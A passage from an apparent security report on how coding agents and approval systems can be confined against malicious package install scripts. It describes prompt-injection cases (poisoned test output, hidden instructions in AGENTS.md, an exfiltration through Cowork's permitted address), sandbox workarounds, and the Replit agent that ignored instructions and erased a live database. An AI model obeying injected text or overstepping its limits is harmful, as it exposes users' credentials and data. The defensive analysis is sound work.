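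Caper avoids the problem by turning the network off. In Caper's sandbox, the Nx script could have read a credential file but could not have posted its contents to GitHub. The report would have shown both the read and the attempted connection.

### Installs need the network

The same setting makes Caper, as tested, unsuitable for the install at the start of this report. With the network off, `npm install example-charts` can't reach the registry, so no script runs and the approver doesn't learn what one would do.

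Suppose npm has already downloaded the packages and only the `example-render` script remains. The script tries to fetch its drawing program and fails because the network is off. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the result of the failed run, because it never runs an allowed command twice. To fetch the program, the script would have to run again with the network on, and nobody would have seen what it does in that run.

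Rolling back a container removes what a command downloaded, but not the data it sent out. Wu and colleagues suggest that a sandbox could allow access to package registries, since anything the registries send back lands in the container and disappears on a rollback. However, the Shai-Hulud worm published infected packages through npm's own registry, and restoring the container would not have removed them.

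They also propose a recording proxy, which receives all the sandbox's network traffic, records each request and answers with a placeholder. The approver would see which server the script contacted and what it tried to send. But a script that receives a placeholder instead of a working program may stop or take a different path. In the axios attack, a proxy would have recorded the request for the attacker's further programs but not delivered them, so the report wouldn't have shown their effects. The approver might still have blocked the install because the server was unfamiliar, although a legitimate `example-render` also contacts its own server.

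SABER uses simulated services, which give fixed replies to requests that its designers expected. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can measure about effects on real services. Simulated services would work even less well for an unknown package, because nobody can prepare replies for a server they don't know about.

*Tether* (2026) builds on `try`, a Linux tool that runs a command on a simulated copy of the file system, lists the changed files and offers to commit them (Horowitz and Heer, *ShellVis*, 2026). Tether also holds network requests, then forwards or drops them. A forwarded request gets a real reply, which solves the placeholder problem. But if the script needs that reply to continue, someone has to decide on the request before knowing the script's later effects. Porter and colleagues described this limit in 2009.

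### Code that waits

Under Caper, as under Latch, malware can check for signs of a sandbox, such as a tracing program or a missing network, and do nothing harmful if it finds them. Caper is less exposed than Latch because it keeps the results of the run it observed, so a script that did nothing harmful in that run has done no harm so far.

The script's files remain, though, and they may do harm later. An install might add a Git hook or put malicious code in a library's main file. Caper's approver has instructions to look for anything a command sets up to run later, and a new hook would appear in the report as a changed file. If the agent then runs `git commit`, Caper observes that command too. But it can't observe a command the developer types in another terminal, or a server that loads the library in production.

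A large install would also be hard to fit in Caper's report, which has a target size of 4 KB and a limit of 8 KB. When there is too much to list, Caper groups files by folder, replaces details with counts and finally summarises the changes. An install with hundreds of dependencies can write thousands of files, so the report could easily omit one malicious line in a library. Neither benchmark includes an install from a real registry.

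Code can also wait in a background process, like the one that the malicious script started at Trigger.dev. Tether pauses any process that is still running when its command exits, then resumes or ends it after the decision. But Tether's tracing stops when the command exits, so a resumed process would run untraced. A Tether policy can therefore block such processes instead.

One run also can't justify a lasting permission. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, Caper observes a single run from the execution closure, and another run may take a different branch because of the date, a random number or a changed file. Caper therefore evaluates every run separately. A user who could answer "don't ask again" after one clean report would lose that protection.

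### Attackers who know about the approver

The damage in the hidden-harm benchmark is easy to recognise once someone looks, because each tool deletes one file or replaces its contents with something like `// removed`. A subtle change that weakens a password check would also appear among the changed lines, but the approver would have to understand the code to see the problem. The benchmark therefore shows that observation exposes hidden file damage, but it provides little evidence about hidden flaws or theft.

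SABER includes theft, and Caper reduced harm in SABER's information-leak tasks from 27.2% to 4.3%. Where data was destroyed, harm fell only from 27.3% to 14.3%.

Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to Caper. Wu and colleagues describe what such an attacker might try. Besides detecting the sandbox or waiting, malicious code could put text into the report that persuades the approving model to allow the command, or split a harmful change across several commands that each look harmless. Caper tells the model to treat everything in the report as evidence and never as instructions, but language models don't always follow such rules, and nobody has measured how reliably they follow this one.

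*Aegis OS* (2026) gives each agent a private copy of the project, lets it work there without approval prompts, and asks for approval before merging its changes into the real project. It also replaces passwords and keys in the sandbox with placeholders, so an attack that gets past the approver does less damage because a script can't copy the real ones from the sandbox.

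## Limiting the authority the code receives

The fifth remedy is to limit what fetched code can access. Before the code runs, the user or the harness decides which files it can open, which servers it can contact and which credentials it can use. Nobody then has to predict what the code would do with anything else. For example, a script can't copy a password that isn't in its sandbox, even if nobody recognises the script as malware.

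### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* lists eight principles for designing secure systems. One is least privilege, which says a program should have only the access its job requires. Another is complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object. A third is fail-safe defaults, under which the system refuses access unless a rule permits it.

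An ordinary install satisfies complete mediation but not least privilege. The operating system checks every file that an install script opens, but it checks against the rights of the user's account, so a request to read the user's SSH key succeeds. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, such as a stored "yes, and don't ask again".

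"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" distinguishes two ways of recording permission. An access control list belongs to an object, such as a file, and names who may use it. A capability is an "unforgeable ticket" that a program holds and presents. Most computers protect a user's SSH key in the first way, with permissions that name the user rather than the program.

### The compiler that erased the billing records

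In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy describes how this went wrong in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, had permission to write in a system folder so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

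Hardy considers several repairs that rely on checking names. The compiler can't reject every file outside the user's own folder, because users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It can't keep a list of sensitive files either, because the list would need updating whenever someone added a sensitive file. Tymshare then let programs state whose authority they were using for each request, but some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority.

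With capabilities, the user would give the compiler the right to write to one output file, and the compiler would hold a separate capability for its statistics. A user without access to the billing file couldn't give the compiler the right to write to it. In Hardy's design, a capability both identifies the file and authorizes writing to it, so the compiler can't combine one person's file name with another's permission.

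*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, proves that access control and object capabilities are fundamentally different. They can seem to record the same facts in a different order, because access control lists who may use each file and object capabilities give each program a set of tickets. npm is in the same position as the compiler, because it acts partly for the user and partly for each package's author.

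### Granting access by choosing a file

*The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) compares two Unix commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, `cp` receives two file names and opens the files itself, so it needs access to any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes them to `cat`, which needs no other access to the file system to do the job. In practice, though, Unix gives both programs all of the user's rights.

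The same idea works for people using a mouse. Miller and colleagues describe Polaris, an experimental system for Windows that ran each application in a separate account with almost no access. When the user double-clicked a spreadsheet or picked it in an "open file" window, Polaris gave Excel access to that one file. The user had to choose a file anyway, so Polaris treated the choice as permission and needed no extra prompt. Polaris let macros run but limited what they could reach, and its users regularly left them switched on. Microsoft later blocked macros in downloaded documents instead.

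Miller and colleagues criticise sandboxes whose limits are fixed at the start, because a program's needs change as it runs. If the limits are too tight, the user faces repeated security prompts and gradually gives up safety. This objection is strong for a word processor, which may need to open any document next, but weaker for an install, which mostly needs to download packages and write them to one folder.

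A common objection to capabilities is that nobody can revoke them or stop them from spreading. Miller and Shapiro reply in *Paradigm Regained* that the supposed proofs of this considered only the recorded arrangement of access rights. A program can instead hand out access to a go-between that forwards requests and can later stop.

### The chart install with three limits

Suppose the harness has downloaded `example-charts` and is about to run the `postinstall` script of `example-render`. The harness lets the script write to its own package folder, read that folder and the system's programs but no secrets, and connect only to npm's registry. The operating system enforces these limits on the script and every program it starts.

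| What the script tries to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the user's SSH key or the project's `.env` file | Fails |
| Post data to GitHub or a stranger's server | Fails |
| Add a Git hook or change the user's settings | Fails |
| Download the drawing program from its publisher's server | Fails until someone permits that server |
| Send data to the registry | Possible, because the registry is permitted |
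| Put malicious code in its own package folder | Succeeds |

These limits work even if nobody notices that a package is malicious. They would have stopped the Nx script from reading most of the credentials it stole and from posting them to GitHub. They would also have stopped `plain-crypto-js` from fetching the axios attacker's other programs, unless those programs were on npm's registry.

In Zhang and colleagues' notation, let *G* be the set of effects the limits permit. If the sandbox works and covers every kind of effect in question, Eff(*τ*) ⊆ *G* for every possible run *τ*. An approval that lists *G* therefore has no gap, even if the script downloads different code each time. The guarantee covers only the execution closure, so if the script plants code that runs in next week's tests, that later run needs its own limits.

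The legitimate download fails too. `example-render` needs its publisher's server, so the user has to permit that address or do without the chart. That decision is still easier than judging whether the script is safe, because it concerns one server and permitting it can't expose a key that the script can't read.

### CapScope: permissions fixed before the agent reads

An agent's own tool calls can also have limits. CapScope, which Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, built for a coding agent called Pi, sets them before the agent reads anything an attacker might have written:

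1. A model sees the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. It predicts which files and commands the task will need.
2. Ordinary code checks the prediction and fixes it as the ceiling for the whole task.
3. When the main agent delegates part of the work, it requests permissions for the sub-agent. CapScope drops any that exceed the ceiling.
4. CapScope checks each tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it, and blocks the call if none covers it.

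Bouras and colleagues write a permission as a pair (*e*, *φ*), where *e* is the kind of effect (reading, writing or running a command) and *φ* is a test of the call's arguments, such as whether a file is inside `src/`. A permission (*e*, *φ*) can be narrowed to (*e*, *φ*′) for a sub-agent only if every argument that passes *φ*′ also passes *φ*.

In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to repair a project's login code. One sub-agent runs the tests and another edits the source. A poisoned test prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed, with a request to write a new key into a source file. The new key would let the attacker forge login tokens. A list of forbidden commands wouldn't catch this edit because it changes an ordinary source file. Under CapScope, the sub-agent that reads the message has no permission to write, so the edit fails.

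The experiment used five small Python repairs. In each run, the researchers hid an instruction to run a project utility or write to a project file, neither of which the repair required. They hid it in one of five places: a README file, an `AGENTS.md` file of instructions for agents, a skill, a source comment or the tests' output. They tried each combination of repair and hiding place three times under each of four permission systems, making 300 runs.

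| Permissions | Runs with the injected effect | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions made almost no difference because the injected actions were ordinary ones that nobody had thought to forbid. Fail-safe defaults avoid this weakness. The shared policy had to allow source edits for the repair, so it also allowed them for the sub-agent that read the poisoned test output.

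The model still proposed the injected action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, so the low rate of harm came from the permissions rather than from the model detecting the attack. All three successful attacks came through `AGENTS.md`. Bouras and colleagues trace the remaining attacks to permissions wider than the subtask needed and to hostile text that influenced how the main agent described the subtask.

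Of the seven failed repairs, two failed because the initial prediction left out write access. In two others, the test-running agent found the right edit, but the work never reached an agent that could make it. The last three fixed the bug but ran out of time. CapScope's runs were slow partly because agents kept retrying blocked calls. The median run time was 208 seconds, much lower than the mean. The test covered only five small projects and one model, Qwen3.5-Flash, so it can't show how often the prediction would be too narrow in a large codebase.

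Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of a permission policy should come from a model's output at any stage, because an attack that corrupts the call could also corrupt the policy. CapScope tries to avoid this by having the model draft the permissions before any hostile text can reach it. But the model sees file names, which an attacker could choose, and the experiment didn't test that route.

Bouras and colleagues consider a process sandbox still necessary because an allowed command can run code from the repository, as `pytest` does when it imports the project's modules. A CapScope permission for `npm install` would likewise cover whatever the install scripts do. For fetched code, their caveat matters more than the 3 in 75 result, because the experiment measured attacks that persuade an agent to make an extra call and did not test packages that do damage during a permitted one.

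CapScope also isn't a capability system in Hardy's sense, as its paper acknowledges. The agent still names files and commands as text, which CapScope looks up in a list. It improves on an ordinary permission list by giving each agent its own.

### The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

An operating-system sandbox limits the running process, so it can cover what CapScope does not. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that Claude Code's sandbox also applies to any scripts and programs that a command starts, so an install script three levels down has the same limits as npm.

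Both products use operating system features, such as Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The Codex column describes Codex's default setting on a user's own computer.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes |
| Where commands can write | The project, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The project and temporary folders |
| Protected places inside the project | Git hooks and settings, editor folders, `.mcp.json` and Claude's own settings, among others | `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` |
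| Secrets on the machine | Readable unless the user blocks them | The user can make chosen files unreadable |
| Network | No sites permitted at first | Off |
| When a prompt appears | When a command needs a new site or has to run outside the sandbox | When a command needs the network or has to write outside the project |

The protected places matter because of what attackers planted in 2026. Neither product lets a sandboxed install script add a Git hook that would later run without the sandbox, and Claude Code also stops it from adding an editor task. The same rule affects legitimate code. The Vite install that Zhang and colleagues traced ran a tool that sets up Git hooks, and that step would presumably fail in either sandbox.

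With the sandbox on, Claude Code by default runs most sandboxed commands without asking. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that this cut permission prompts by 84%. The figure doesn't show how much harm the sandbox prevents, but fewer prompts should at least reduce approval fatigue.

The remaining prompts also give the user different information. According to Anthropic, Claude Code in Manual mode asks the user the first time a command needs to reach a new site. A user installing the good version of axios would be asked about npm's registry. With the malicious version, the same command would also have tried to reach the server that held the attacker's other programs, and a second prompt naming that server would have distinguished the two installs. But the prompt shows only the site, not what the code would send there, and a user who approves nearly every prompt may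 well approve this one.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how a Codex user can grant more network access than intended. If the user turns on the network so that an install can work, commands can reach any server unless the user also turns on a separate proxy that enforces a list of permitted sites. For its own staff, OpenAI permits expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

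Codex's cloud version divides the work into two phases. During setup, commands can use the network and any secrets the user has configured. OpenAI then removes the secrets and, by default, turns off the network before the agent starts. This protects the secrets from the agent. But setup commands also install dependencies, so a malicious install script would run while both the secrets and the network are available, and could send the secrets out.

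Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Its built-in file tools follow permission rules, while hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. Anthropic reports that in three vulnerabilities disclosed between mid-2025 and January 2026, code ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a cloned repository's settings file defined a hook, and Claude Code ran it before asking whether to trust the folder. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it reads such settings.

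An internal Anthropic test shows why a boundary is useful even when the user is attentive. In February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that looked like routine instructions but included a request to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic argues that a classifier had nothing to detect, because the instruction came from the user, and that only limits on files and network access would work in such a case.

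### Confining one package at a time

A sandbox around a whole program gives all the program's packages the same access. If a sales application needs the customer database and the network, its text-formatting library can use them too. Miller and colleagues point out that in such a program a function for calculating square roots could overwrite the user's spreadsheet.

In an object-capability language, code can use a resource only if it holds a reference to that resource. It can get the reference by creating the resource, by receiving the reference when it starts, or by receiving it later from code that already has it. Miller and colleagues imagine an email program whose small start-up module receives all the program's access and divides it among the other modules. The encryption library never receives the address book, so a hostile version couldn't send itself to the user's friends.

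Any JavaScript package can normally load the standard modules for files and networking. Deno instead starts a program without access to files, the network or environment variables. The user can grant each of these, and can limit a grant to a single folder or server. These permissions apply to the whole program, so a charting package and everything it depends on get the same access as the rest of the program. If the user lets the program start other programs, those run outside Deno's limits.

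LavaMoat, from the makers of the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask, limits each package to the built-in modules, global functions and other packages that a policy file lists for it. LavaMoat can draft this file by analysing the code, and developers can review changes to it after an update. If a hijacked release of a text formatter tries to connect to the network for the first time, the connection fails unless someone has added network access to the policy.

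A policy that limits the code's access covers malicious code that runs on import, which blocking install scripts doesn't. But it wouldn't restrict an install script that starts a separate program, and it can't divide the access of native code. A policy generated from an infected package will also allow whatever access the malicious code needs. A package that needs network access, such as axios, could still send data to the wrong server.

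### Data that leaves through permitted sites

A network allowlist restricts where code can connect, but a permitted site may let anyone store data there. Anthropic learned this from Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Cowork could always contact Anthropic's own servers because it can't work without them.

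An outside researcher showed how an attacker could steal files through a permitted address. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder. The proxy let the upload through because the address was on its allowlist. Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant" that covers every function available at that address.

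The fix was a second proxy that inspects traffic to Anthropic's servers and passes only requests that carry the session's own token, so the attacker's key no longer works from inside the virtual machine. Anthropic notes that the operating-system isolation held throughout and that the proxy it had written itself failed.

npm's registry has the same weakness as a permitted site. Anyone with an account can publish there, so an install script could in principle bring an attacker's token and publish whatever it had read. The limit on reading secrets therefore matters even when the registry is the only permitted site. A company could also point installs at an internal mirror that serves packages but accepts no uploads.

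Sites such as GitHub are harder to restrict because developers need to send data there. Anthropic warns that allowing such a broad domain can let data out. Its standard proxy allows or blocks a connection based on the hostname the program supplies, without decrypting the traffic, so some techniques can disguise the real destination. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can apply stricter rules, but it can then read everything that passes through, including passwords.

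### Credentials that the work requires

Some installs need a credential, for example to download a company's private packages. Blocking all secrets would stop them.

Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of the real credential. When a command sends the placeholder to a permitted site, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real value. The user should limit each credential to particular sites, because otherwise the proxy will insert it in requests to any permitted site. This masking works for environment variables and, on Linux, for files. On macOS, sandboxed commands can't read a masked file.

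A script can't steal the real token, but it can use it while the install runs. If the masked token allows publishing, a worm inside the sandbox could send the registry a request to publish an infected package, and the proxy would supply the real token, making the proxy a confused deputy too. Preventing this requires limiting what the token allows, for instance to downloading.

The second Shai-Hulud worm infected Postman's packages but not Trigger.dev's, partly because only Postman's build had access to a token for publishing.

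Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use them. Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine and gives the session a weaker token, which can be revoked without affecting the user's own credentials. But a token that expires in an hour is still valid during the install, and the Shai-Hulud worm needed only minutes to spread. Expiry therefore mainly protects against attackers who steal a token and use it later.

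Separate credentials for separate purposes also help when no attacker is involved. UT Austin's *Authorization you build* recounts a July 2025 incident on the coding platform Replit. The user had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, but it ran a database update, `npm run db:push`, that erased live records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The records were later restored. One credential had given access to both the test database and the live one. With a credential for the test database alone, the same command could not have changed the live records.

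### Harmful output from a confined run

Even a perfectly confined install produces files that somebody will use. The install script can change its own package so that the finished program leaks customers' data once it runs on the company's servers, where the sandbox on the developer's machine has no effect.

The signing-key example shows how small such a change can be. CapScope prevents the agent that runs the tests from making the edit, but some agent must be able to edit source files, and one line in the wrong place is enough. If the build server or the production server has its own limits, those limits apply to the planted code when it runs. For example, a payment service could be allowed to contact only the bank and its own database.

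After the install, a harness could also restore the package's published files and keep only the compiled module or downloaded program from what the script wrote, after comparing it with a hash that somebody has checked. This undoes the script's changes to the readable code, but somebody still has to judge the compiled part.

### Limits that users loosen

When a command fails in a sandbox, the quickest fix is often to run it without one. Claude Code can do this itself. In Manual mode, the user sees a prompt that marks the retry as unsandboxed, but if a stored rule already allows the command, the retry runs without a prompt. A user who once permitted every `npm` command has therefore also permitted installs outside the sandbox, perhaps without realising it.

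Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox at all, most database clients can't connect from inside it, and npm may need to write to a folder outside the project. Users can exempt a command from the sandbox by its text, but an exempt command runs with their full access. If `docker compose` is exempt, Claude can edit the file of instructions that the command follows and then run the command outside the sandbox.

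Most of these problems have narrower fixes. A user can permit one more folder or site and keep the command sandboxed. In auto mode, Claude lists the sites a command needs, and a classifier reviews them together with the command. The permission ends when the command does, so a list of permitted sites doesn't build up over months. However, the agent can also ask for whatever site the last attempt failed to reach, so a malicious script can prompt a request for a site by failing to reach it.

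Codex can use a model to review actions, but only those that already need approval. Under OpenAI's default policy, the model checks for destructive actions, lasting changes to security settings, credential searches and signs of data theft. If the reviewing model fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

An organisation's administrators can remove the choice by making Claude Code refuse to start without its sandbox, blocking retries outside it and fixing the list of permitted sites. Cowork's original design went further by putting the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so that no program outside could make an exception. Anthropic later moved the agent out because Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, but the code the agent runs stays inside. Companies' security software still can't inspect what happens inside the virtual machine, so administrators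 have to rely on activity logs they collect afterwards.
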